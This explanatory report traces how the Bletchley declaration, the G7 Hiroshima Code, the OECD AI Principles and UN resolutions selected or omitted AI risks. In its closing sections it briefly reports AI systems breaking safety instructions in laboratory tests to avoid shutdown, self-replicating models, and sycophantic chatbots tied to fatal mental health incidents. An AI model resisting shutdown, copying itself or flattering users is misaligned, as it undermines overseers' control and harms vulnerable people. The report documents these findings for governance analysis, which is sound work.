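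The declaration's next paragraph reserves "particular safety risks" for frontier AI, and the agenda near the end is entirely about building a shared scientific understanding of these risks and developing policies in each country to deal with them. Governments most concerned about catastrophe therefore got a work programme, while those most concerned about bias got a mention of it in the text.

Naming misuse and loss of control also had a diplomatic advantage, because it did not accuse any government of anything. In the scope paper, officials said they wanted to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The declaration leaves out the word "non-state" but does not mention misuse by states. State surveillance would have been a much harder subject with China attending, as would the market power of American companies with the United States there.

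The British government had to defend its invitation to China. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He accepted that concerns about Chinese surveillance were legitimate, but argued that global rules would mean little without China's signature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the British reasoning similarly, saying that China's interests diverged from those of democracies but that governments needed its participation to deal with potential catastrophes. At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, offered more collaboration towards an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

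Other clauses made signing easier still. The declaration says countries may classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase it uses twice. That leaves room for both the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, and China's very different system. Governments wary of regulation could point to the phrase "pro-innovation". A passage on closing the digital divide and building up developing countries' capacity in AI suits signatories such as India and Kenya. None of this proves that these states asked for the clauses that suit them.

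It is hard to say how much the declaration's structure mattered. The British government chose whom to invite, and its scope paper referred to a small number of countries. Since the invited countries were friendly and the declaration imposed no legal duties, they might all have signed a differently organised text too.

Despite the agreement on paper, participants at the summit disagreed about the dangers of AI. Martin described three camps: some participants feared human extinction, optimists, notably from Meta, considered the dangers modest, and "securo-pragmatists", among whom he placed himself, saw a series of separate and manageable problems. He thought the summit's most important unresolved problem was the lack of consensus on what the challenges were.

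Readers outside were just as divided about what the declaration emphasised. Sunak said it helped secure the long-term future of "our children and grandchildren". Rashik Parmar, then head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed its attention to current problems. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that he considered disinformation more pressing than speculation about existential risk.

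### "Catastrophic", but never "existential"

An existential risk usually means one that threatens humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its future. A catastrophe can be much smaller, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country. By writing "serious, even catastrophic, harm", the signatories included extinction for those who feared it without requiring anyone else to call it plausible.

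There is no evidence that a government removed the word "existential". The sentence in the October draft already had "catastrophic", and no earlier version with the stronger word has come to light. British officials may have judged that "existential" would not win agreement. Their own discussion paper called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The word "existential" was also becoming less precise. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In it she called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are forms of misuse, "existential threats" (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then asked whether it was not also existential for an older man when he loses his health care plan because of a faulty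 algorithm, or for a family when biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison. Signatories might therefore have agreed on the word and meant quite different things by it.

### The dispute over the summit's scope

Harris's questions were part of a wider complaint that the summit's scope was too narrow. Days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed an open letter to Sunak. They argued that the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that AI was already harming these people. Fortune (2023) also reported complaints from civil society groups that the organisers had shut them out, although the declaration gives civil society a role in making AI safe.

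Critics objected to both the summit's choice of subjects and its choice of participants. The organisers said that a focused discussion required a limit of about 100 participants. They held a ministerial meeting with civil society groups and arranged four official events beforehand, with the Royal Society and other bodies, to hear a wider range of views. Critics could fairly reply that attending a workshop gives a group less influence than attending the summit. An Oxford academic quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) wanted technology executives to be less prominent because they have a financial interest in how governments regulate them. The academic also thought President Biden's executive order of 30 October had done more for human rights and fairness than the summit.

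The American government signed the declaration but also raised the objection about which risks to focus on. In a briefing relayed by Bilbassy-Charters (2023) in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, a White House official said that many people wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats, and that Harris would argue for addressing present harms as well. In her speech, Harris defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk". The declaration's text was already final, so the speech cannot have changed it. American negotiators may have made the same argument in October, which would help explain the paragraph on fairness and privacy, but no source reports that they did.

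Some critics distrusted the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, who had called "frontier model" a moving target that excluded existing models from regulation. He was responding to the companies' definition, which required a frontier model to exceed the best existing ones. The British definition uses the phrase "match or exceed", so it includes the leading models of the day. Strait's point still applies to simpler systems, such as the algorithm in Harris's health care example.

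The UK government explained the summit's choice of subjects in its scope paper, before most critics objected to that choice. It wrote that it did not wish to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, but that existing international processes were better placed to deal with them and the summit should not duplicate that work. It mentioned the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, along with Britain's own plans for regulation.

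This division of labour is partly reasonable, because the OECD's AI Principles had covered fairness and privacy since 2019, while no comparable meeting of governments had dealt with frontier AI. But it left bias to the OECD and the G7, and several Bletchley signatories, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to neither and so had no vote there.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the declaration but warned that its narrow scope must not draw effort away from present harms. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he pointed out that problems such as bias affect a huge range of AI systems already in use, many of them in vulnerable communities. Cuéllar recalled that some delegates made the same case at the summit and others wanted more attention to developing countries. He wrote that few people there denied that these issues were important.

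The organisers' answer is weaker on market power, which the scope paper does not assign to other forums as it does bias and automation. Market power did come up at Bletchley, in an argument about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Cuéllar explained that such models are easier to misuse, but that they could also help keep economic power from concentrating in a handful of companies. Delegates who wanted to restrict open models because of misuse therefore risked strengthening the largest developers. The declaration includes misuse but not the concentration of economic power.

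## How did the G7 and the OECD arrive at their lists of risks?

The G7 took most of the risk list in its Hiroshima Code from promises that American AI companies had made to the White House three months earlier. The OECD started from the work of an expert group in 2019 and revised its text in 2024 after a review by its staff. Both lists also reflect governments' answers when the OECD asked which risks worried them most.

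### The questionnaire to G7 members

At their May 2023 meeting in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up discussions on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A presentation by Japan AISI (2025), the Japanese AI safety institute, reproduces the topics the leaders suggested: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use. The topics did not include weapons or loss of control.

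The leaders also wanted to take stock quickly of opportunities and challenges, so the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire. It published the results on 7 September in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), describing them as a snapshot of the first half of the year. Disinformation came first. Canada's privacy commissioner, in remarks to parliament (openparliament.ca), listed copyright next, privacy third, and then exaggerated bias and discrimination.

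The form of the questionnaire probably affected the answers. That December the OECD put some of the same questions to a wider group of governments. Each government had to choose five risks from a ready-made list (OECD, 2024). If G7 members answered in the same way, OECD staff had largely decided in advance which harms those members could pick. A government that considered one risk far worse than the other four could not show this.

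G7 digital ministers met the week the results came out. They drew their common list of priority risks from the OECD report, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). They also agreed that a code of conduct for AI developers was urgently needed, and prepared an outline. In October the European Commission surveyed outside groups to guide the G7's work. CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, replied with four recommendations, including one to adapt the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act to generative AI.

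The list of risks in the finished Code begins with weapons and cyberattacks and omits copyright, though anyone who had read only the September documents would have expected a code about disinformation, copyright and privacy.

### What the Code took from the White House

The likely explanation is a set of eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the US government in July 2023, the text of which is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by the privacy group EPIC.

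In the first commitment, the companies promised to have people attack their most powerful new models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with particular attention to five subjects. Action 1 of the Hiroshima Code includes all five in the same order.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as systems that "lower barriers to entry" | Keeps the phrase on barriers; adds nuclear risks and "including for non-state actors" |
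| Cyberattack | "Cyber capabilities" that "aid" the discovery and use of software weaknesses | "Offensive cyber capabilities" that "enable" it; the rest is unchanged |
| Tool use | "The effects of system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems | Keeps the phrase as an example of risks to health and safety; adds critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that can "make copies of themselves" | Almost the same words; adds models "training other models" |
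| Society | "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" | Adds risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of law, including privacy law |
| Democracy | Not on the list | "Threats to democratic values and human rights", including disinformation and harm to privacy |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | A single event with effects across a whole city, field of activity or community |

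The copying is clearest in the row on cyberattack, where 27 consecutive words are identical, including a caveat that the same capabilities can be useful for defence. In the row on weapons, the White House wrote "design, acquisition, or use" and the G7 wrote "design acquisition, or use". The G7 seems to have dropped the first comma by mistake while copying.

In the comparison of declarations, the Hiroshima Code counts as naming loss of control only because of its line on self-replication. The first half of that line comes from the companies' commitments. The G7 leaders had not suggested the subject in May.

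The White House text treats tool use as a separate subject, covering what a model might do once it can operate other software or machines. The G7 made it an example of a danger to health and safety, which makes it clearer who might get hurt.

The G7's additions show its own priorities. Disinformation, the top answer in the questionnaire, is not among the five subjects for red-teaming, although the companies promised tools for identifying AI-generated content in another commitment. The G7 placed disinformation under threats to democratic values. Privacy appears twice in the additions, once as a matter of law and once as a right. Copyright appears elsewhere in the Code, in action 11 on data. The origin of the item on chain reactions is unclear.

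The similarities extend beyond the list. Eight of the Code's eleven actions correspond to the eight commitments and often repeat their phrases, such as "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws. The other three cover risk management policies, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The G7 also borrowed from the OECD. The sentence in action 1 about being able to trace "datasets, processes, and decisions" closely follows the 2019 AI Principles, which all seven G7 countries had already accepted.

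The G7 also weakened the promise slightly. The companies had said they would give the five subjects "significant attention", whereas organisations following the Code devote "attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate". But the Code covers more systems. It applies to the most advanced ones in general, including those already on the market, while the companies' commitments, where they mentioned particular models, covered only those more powerful than anything then released.

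It is not known who brought the White House wording to the G7. The United States is the obvious candidate, because the Biden administration promised in the July document to "work with allies and partners on a strong international code of conduct". Other members had good reason to accept the text, since several of the largest developers had already agreed to much of it. It is also not known whether officials or company staff first wrote down the five subjects.

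### What a developer can test

The ministers' decision to address the Code to developers also influenced which harms it includes. Action 1 lists seven risks for testers to look for, and some of them are well suited to testing. Testers can ask a model for help with making a nerve agent and have chemists judge the answer. They can put a model on an isolated computer and see whether it can copy its own files to another machine. These tests show what that particular model can do, and its developer can respond by retraining it or delaying its release.

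Testing a model cannot show whether its owner has too much market power, because a small new company and a dominant one could own identical models. A competition authority would have to examine the company's market share, its contracts and its control of chips or data. It would also be odd to ask a company to list its own size among the dangers of its product. Job losses are hard to test for as well, because they depend on what thousands of employers do with a model after its release.

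Testing does not fully explain the choice of risks, though. A developer can measure a model's electricity use more easily than its effect on democracy, yet action 1 includes only the effect on democracy. The White House wrote its list for red-teamers, who have no particular reason to measure electricity use, and the G7 seems to have built on that list without reconsidering every possible harm.

The OECD's later *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the form companies use to report on how they follow the Code, gives the seven risks more weight. One question is how a company identifies the risks in action 1 "and possibly others, if appropriate", so a company can answer in full without considering market power or jobs.

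### The OECD's 2019 Principles

The OECD had been working on AI for longer than the G7. It held a forum on the subject in 2016, followed by conferences and studies, and then brought together more than 50 experts to prepare a set of principles. The experts came from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community.

Governments, not the experts, approved the final text. As the OECD told ministers in 2024, its Digital Policy Committee, where member governments sit, drafted a Recommendation from the expert group's final paper. The committee consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting in March 2019, two months before ministers adopted it.

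The original text lists risks only once, in the principle on robustness, security and safety, which calls on those who build or run AI to manage risks "including privacy, digital security, safety and bias". These are sensible worries about the systems most people had in mind in 2019. The principle on transparency refers to a system's "prediction, recommendation or decision", as when software approves a loan. The OECD added "content" to its definition of an AI system only in November 2023, to make clear that the text also applied to generative AI.

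### What changed in 2024

OECD staff based their five-year review of the Principles partly on a database of national AI policies and partly on the December 2023 questionnaire. By then 46 countries had adhered to the Principles, eight of them outside the OECD, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

Governments chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity most often. Most also chose bias and discrimination, and risks to safety. But few governments seem to have answered. The note below the chart of risks lists seven respondents, while the note below the matching chart of opportunities lists seventeen. One of the figures may be a mistake, but even seventeen is well under half of the 46. Three governments added risks of their own: threats to security, polarisation and damage to social cohesion, and threats to human rights and democratic processes. None of the three added concentration of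 power, though it may already have been among the choices.

The staff proposed changes in April 2024. Ministers adopted the revised text in May, and it includes wording on all the subjects below.

| Subject added or made explicit | Reason that OECD staff gave |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | Generative AI produces increasingly convincing content, and governments had made the problem a priority |
| Misuse, and use outside the intended purpose | People can repurpose a system in ways its designers did not foresee |
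| Ways to override, repair or retire a system | The discussion of loss of control at Bletchley |
| Intellectual property rights | Concern had grown sharply with generative AI |
| Labour rights | No separate reason |
| Environmental sustainability | Its importance had grown over five years |

The staff also moved the list of risks to the principle on accountability because they thought risk management applied to all the principles. They changed "bias" to "harmful bias" so that the text would be about bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination.

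Two of these subjects are "mentioned" in the Principles but not "named" because the staff described the danger in their reasoning and left it out of the text they proposed. On loss of control, the staff wrote about the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems" but recommended only mechanisms for dealing with systems that behave badly, which governments adopted. On the environment, they described AI's energy and water use and its greenhouse gas emissions, then suggested a "minor addition" on sustainability.

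The milder wording was already in the staff's proposal, so we can't assume that governments negotiated the dangers out of the text. The staff may have expected objections. They may also just have been following the style of the document. The Principles are mostly instructions, so drafters tend to rewrite worries as instructions too.

The change on loss of control does show how a harm discussed at one summit can end up in another body's declaration. Governments discussed it at Bletchley in November 2023, OECD staff cited that discussion in April 2024, and by May the OECD had a clause on shutting systems down. The staff's summary of the updates they wanted, however, does not include market power. They came closest in proposing that governments foster an "inclusive" digital ecosystem, meaning one that gives many kinds of users access to computing power, data and other resources. The 2019 text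 already encouraged competition but did not say what might endanger it.

### The experts' ten priority risks

Another OECD project did take up concentration of power. In 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures to look at longer-term benefits, risks and policies. It based the group's remit on feedback from the working party where governments discuss AI, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

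The group began with a survey. From research, earlier meetings and members' suggestions, the staff drew up 131 items, of which 43 were risks, 21 were benefits and 67 were possible solutions. The OECD (2024) described the scoring in its summary of the group's second meeting. Members gave each item two marks from 0 to 10:

- *Importance* was how much governments should focus on the item, taking into account both the size of its effects and how probable they were. An 8 meant that it was among the most important issues for governments.
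- *Actionability* was how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming that they had the political will. The staff suggested thinking 10 to 20 years ahead.

The staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item, because an average can hide differences of opinion. Members asked the staff to make clear that a low score for actionability meant a problem was hard to solve and was no reason to ignore it. Some suspected that subjects such as AI safety had scored well because people favour familiar topics.

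Concentration of power ranked high from the start. For the September 2023 meeting, the staff sketched some undesirable futures based on items in both the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. One was "AI concentrates power in harmful ways". The summary also records particular agreement on controlling dangerous models while limiting concentrations of power.

After further discussion the group had 38 risks, and the final study, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), reduced these to ten priorities. The organisation's blog post about it, the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, gives them in this order:

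1. More sophisticated cyberattacks
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Races between companies or countries that put speed before safety
4. AI systems whose objectives do not match human intentions
5. Excessive concentration of power
6. Accidents and disasters in critical systems
7. Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy
8. Governments' inability to keep up with the technology
9. Opaque systems and a lack of accountability
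10. Greater inequality

Concentration of power is one of ten risks chosen from 38 in the OECD study, and preventing it is also one of the study's ten policy priorities. The ten risks are numbered, but the OECD does not say that the first is worse than the tenth.

The blog post describes this risk more fully than any of the six declarations. It covers both market power and national advantage, noting that a few companies in a few countries dominate AI research and computing power. It also reports some experts' concern that whoever controls key AI systems could use that position to gain political power, which could lead to mass surveillance and authoritarian rule. The post therefore presents market power as a danger partly because it could lead to political control. To prevent this, the OECD suggests fair competition, stronger regulators, publicly available technology and international cooperation.

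At a meeting in June 2024, which the OECD (2024) also summarised, some members asked for more work on concentration among companies and among countries, and for recommendations on what to do about it. They were especially concerned about computing power, because those who control access to it can influence how AI develops.

### Why the experts' list stayed out of the Principles

Experts can rank a risk highly even if some of them think it is nonsense. If 60 experts rate a risk's importance 9 out of 10 and five rate it 2, the average is still about 8.5. An OECD Recommendation, however, needs the mutual agreement of all the members under the organisation's founding convention, so a single government that felt as strongly as those five experts could keep out any mention of the risk.

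The experts also had less at stake than governments. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A government that adopts a Recommendation does so publicly, and the OECD will later ask what it has done about it. The blog post on the ten risks ends with a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

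In June 2024 Rossi presented ideas for the group's second year, including using different types of publication for different material. Formal OECD papers would suit subjects on which views were aligned and the full support of member countries was most useful. Blog posts and working papers could carry more exploratory material.

Timing played a smaller part. Ministers could not have consulted the finished study, which came out on 14 November 2024, six months after they had revised the Principles. But OECD staff had access to the early survey results in September 2023, well before they proposed their changes.

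This doesn't show that a government blocked a sentence on concentration of power. The staff's summary of proposed updates didn't mention the subject, so it may never have come up in the negotiations. Governments also didn't oppose every discussion of it. Their working party was due to review the experts' draft before publication, and the published version still included concentration of power.

### Did companies shape the categories?

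The gap may exist because the most powerful companies helped to write the texts. Bradley McNeil, a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada, makes a version of this argument in *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*. McNeil thinks that large technology companies have adopted the language of human rights and democratic values inside international organisations and used it to promote rules that suit them, which favour innovation, flexible guidance and technical tools over binding law. On this view, a company can support "trustworthy AI" as long as the term isn't taken to include a limit on the company's size.

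McNeil's conference presentation describes how companies take part in the OECD's work. They answer consultations, write for the OECD's AI blog and sit on its expert groups, including the one on AI futures. Business at OECD, which represents employers there, advises on the whole digital agenda and organises events with the OECD. In 2024, Business at OECD published a report on putting the AI Principles into practice, and McNeil lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and IBM in connection with it. McNeil also points to tools that companies promote as answers to policy problems, such as Google's model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails.

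This is good evidence that companies had access, and it makes influence plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that they shaped the list of risks. To show that, someone would need to compare the companies' submissions with successive drafts and find a harm that was added or removed as they had asked. McNeil's presentation outlines the argument but does not include this comparison.

The usual reply is that trade unions and civil society groups took part too. Both had members in the 2019 expert group, and both have formal advisory bodies at the OECD, as business does. Some of the results suit them better than they suit AI companies. In 2024 the OECD added labour rights to its list of risks, along with intellectual property rights, which writers and artists accuse AI developers of violating. The futures group also fits McNeil's argument poorly, because it made concentration of power a priority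 even though one of its three chairs worked for IBM.

However, having a seat does not guarantee equal influence. A large company can send specialists to every meeting and pay for reports, which few unions can afford to do on AI. One member of the futures group made a similar point in June 2024 when proposing a wider survey on AI safety. The member wanted the survey to concentrate on academics and civil society because the private sector was already regularly consulted. The futures group's work is also a weak test of the argument because its list binds nobody, and a company has far less reason to resist a sentence in an expert study than one in a text that governments adopt.

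The first five of the seven risks in the G7's Hiroshima Code follow a White House document that seven AI companies had already agreed to. This is the best evidence that companies influenced the wording. In that document, the companies accepted that their models might help someone build a weapon, but they made no commitment about their own market power.

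## What happens to a list of risks when all UN members negotiate it?

When all 193 UN members negotiate a text on AI, they add harms that matter most to poorer countries and leave out most of the dangers of the most advanced systems. They have also excluded military AI from the mandate of the UN's own scientific panel. The first draft of the Global Digital Compact already left loss of control and biological weapons out of its section on AI, so the surviving drafts only partly support the conclusion that UN negotiations weaken lists of risks.

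### The American and Chinese resolutions

Resolutions 78/265, led by the United States, and 78/311, led by China, both passed without a vote and with more than 120 sponsors. The Chinese text names far fewer harms. The first sponsors of the American draft included the whole G7 and ten African countries, but not China, India or Russia.

The operative part of both resolutions opens with the same promise, to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". This suited almost everyone, because developing countries got their main concern into the first paragraph and richer countries took on little. Both texts call for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government can decline to share its technology.

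The other shared element is the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The White House used it in July 2023 as the title of the AI companies' voluntary commitments. The United States then put it in the title of its resolution, China repeated it, and in 2025 the Assembly made it the first topic for the new Global Dialogue. States can agree on the phrase without agreeing on which risks concern them, because it describes the kind of AI they want.

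China's resolution also includes a risk that states pose to AI development. In it, the UN General Assembly notes "with concern" that actions contrary to international law could hinder the development of AI. The text does not identify these actions, but ABC News reported that on the day of adoption China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI. The sentence may allude to measures like that one, but it was vague enough for the United States to support the resolution.

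American diplomats kept some of their own concerns out of the text too. The American representative introduced resolution 78/265 by noting the many "existential challenges" that AI poses, according to the United Nations record of the March meeting, but the word "existential" does not appear in the resolution.

### The Global Digital Compact, draft by draft

The Compact is the best case for studying how negotiation changes a list of risks, because several of its drafts are public. The table tracks the section on AI through the first three drafts.

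| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | First revision, 15 May | Second revision, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | "The central role" | "The vital role" | "A critical role" |
| Scientific panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning if necessary | No fixed interval, no early warning | Annual |
| Panel's other work | Definitions and taxonomies | The same, plus ways to reduce risks | Gaps in knowledge, emerging opportunities and challenges |
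| Forum for discussion | Dialogue among experts from AI safety institutes, companies, universities and civil society | Contact group of government experts | Dialogue among member states |
| Global fund | $100 million at launch | $100 million at launch | No sum |
| Harm to jobs and the environment | Absent | Jobs | Jobs and the environment |
| Military AI | The dialogue promotes standards on "non-military AI safety" | No exclusion | Refers to AI "in the non-military domain" |

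In late April the United States objected to much of the zero draft. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes a confidential American paper that diplomats had given to other governments. It was a response to the UN AI Advisory Body, which had proposed a scientific panel, a high-level contact group and a fund with an initial $10 billion. The Americans called all proposals for new panels, funds or other mechanisms "premature". They did not accept that the UN system should be "at the center of multilateral AI work", and they warned other governments not to read resolution 78/265 as a request for new UN agencies to take on new functions.

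The paper gave practical reasons. UN agencies already worked on AI, so the Food and Agriculture Organization could deal with food security and the World Meteorological Organization with forecasting. A scientific panel might also fail to reach consensus on technical questions, which could make it counterproductive. Dividing the work among agencies would suit harms that fall within one agency's field, but it is harder to see which agency would have taken on loss of control.

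By contrast, a Chinese diplomat told the opening session in April that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance", and that member states should lead the process, which should respect national sovereignty, according to Lynch.

The first revision, three weeks after Lynch's article, dropped the word "central", and the second removed the fund's $100 million. "Vital" and "critical" are still strong words, but a body can have a critical role without being at the centre. The timing fits the American objections, though other delegations also feared duplication, and no source attributes a particular change to a particular government. The United States lost on the main point, since both the panel and the dialogue were kept.

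Negotiators removed some risks from the text and added others. The first revision dropped the zero draft's sentence about "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown", along with the early warnings. But it also mentioned possible damage to employment, and the second revision added possible damage to the environment and a commitment to "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) likewise described the June text as lighter in some places and stronger in others.

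None of the three drafts names biological weapons or loss of control in its section on AI, so negotiators did not delete these risks from the zero draft. The diplomats who wrote that draft may have expected objections, or they may have been thinking mainly about development, the subject of most of the Compact.

On 11 July the facilitators tried to close the negotiations with a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline, in this case 16 July. Their draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), narrowed the fifth objective from emerging technologies in general to AI alone. Several states objected. The draft had not been published, which civil society groups complained about in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). A blog post, *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), lists the European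 Union, the G77 and the United States among the objectors, but this is thin evidence, and a list of objectors would not show which sentences they disliked.

World leaders adopted the Compact in September. A Russian-led attempt to prevent this made little progress, according to Souter (2024) in *Inside the Digital Society*. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), quotes the final text on AI. Under that wording, the panel is to assess impacts, risks and opportunities, and the dialogue is open to "all relevant stakeholders" as well as governments. The June draft had only allowed outsiders to submit their views.

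### How the military exclusion grew

The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to a later resolution. Over the summer of 2025, negotiators made the exclusion of military AI much stricter.

| Date | Text | Wording on military AI | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | Defines the systems covered as those "in the non-military domain" | The resolution |
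| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes" | The resolution |
| June 2025 | Second revision of 79/325 | Describes the Compact's commitments as belonging to the non-military domain | The Compact |
| June 2025 | Third revision | Repeats the wording of 78/311 almost exactly | The new resolution |
| July 2025 | Fourth revision, kept in the final text | "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are limited to the non-military domain" | The panel and the dialogue |

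In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase was only background, and nothing in that draft would have stopped scientists on the panel from studying autonomous weapons. For the third revision, negotiators took agreed language from the Chinese-led resolution of 2024 that disclaimed any effect on military AI but did not mention the panel. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, made the decisive change by extending the limit to whatever the two bodies do.

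The drafts do not show who asked for military AI to be excluded. CSIS took the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums. That is plausible, and the UN AI Advisory Body had suggested that governments could discuss limits on military AI at existing weapons talks in Geneva. States with advanced armed forces also had an obvious interest in keeping independent scientists away from the subject, but that does not show that they proposed the exclusion.

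The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325. Its limit on military AI appears only in the preamble, but the panel has treated it as binding.

The resolution itself names almost no harms. The Assembly asks the panel to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" and gives the Dialogue seven topics, including human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Of the harms in the comparison of declarations, the resolution names only unequal access, by referring to digital divides and gaps in capacity.

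States also reconsidered whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. In June they considered a separate resolution on AI governance. The July draft called for negotiations on a declaration setting out "common understandings on priority areas", which companies and other groups could also endorse. By August states had dropped the declaration and replaced the negotiations with "consultations".

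### The panel and its first report

Resolution 79/325 gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes the names and the General Assembly appoints them. The final text requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which earlier drafts only encouraged.

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the choice of panel members. According to CSIS, many Western states wanted a process based on expertise and independence, while many developing countries stressed states' right to shape the panel. The July draft dropped a reference to government nominations, but the final text restored it.

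The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. They come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Eight members come from African countries, and only nine come from the G7. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

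The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and the safety of children
- management, governance and reliability

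The report is much more direct about advanced AI than any of the UN texts that states negotiated. It warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slower risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes criminals using AI in cyberattacks and says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also says that in laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

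The panel also found that chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes have played a part in severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. It also covers AI-generated sexual images of children, emotional dependence on AI companions and the concentration of AI capabilities.

The scientists could be more direct because they did not need the agreement of every government. Under the resolution, states can comment on the panel's work up to twice a year, but the report does not need their approval. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's members, and no member has to endorse every point. The OECD's expert group on AI futures had a similar freedom when it listed risks that the OECD Principles do not name.

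This freedom did not extend to military uses of AI. In a short passage on its mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes resolution 79/325 and explains that the report therefore does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. It extends the exclusion to malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, "to the extent that they concern military ...".

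The report still includes the same kind of misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists, as a gap in the evidence. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy dangerous biological agents, but scientists still know little about how large the risk is. If a model can explain how to make a virus spread more easily, for example, the panel can assess the danger that a criminal group will use the explanation, but not the danger that an army laboratory will.

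The practical loss may be modest for biology, because a test of what a model knows is informative whoever uses the model. The loss is greater for systems that select targets or guide weapons, because they have no close civilian equivalent and work on civilian AI won't cover them.

This is the clearest case of an omission written into a mandate. The cause of most omissions is undocumented, but here the wording of the exclusion is public, its last drafts are dated, and the scientists cite it as their reason for leaving the subject out. Simply not mentioning a risk did not have the same effect. The General Assembly's earlier texts had also left out loss of control, but they did not forbid anyone to study it, and the panel wrote about it at length.

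The exclusion applies to the panel and the Dialogue, but not to Secretary-General António Guterres. He said in 2024 that he was "deeply troubled" by reports that the Israeli military had used AI to identify targets in Gaza. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which begins in 2027.

### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it.

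ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that discussions covered four themes: opportunities and implications; AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. Speakers raised AI's energy and water use, discrimination, threats to privacy, and unsafe AI companions for children. In the safety discussion, panellists complained that developers often build safeguards without evidence and with too little human oversight.

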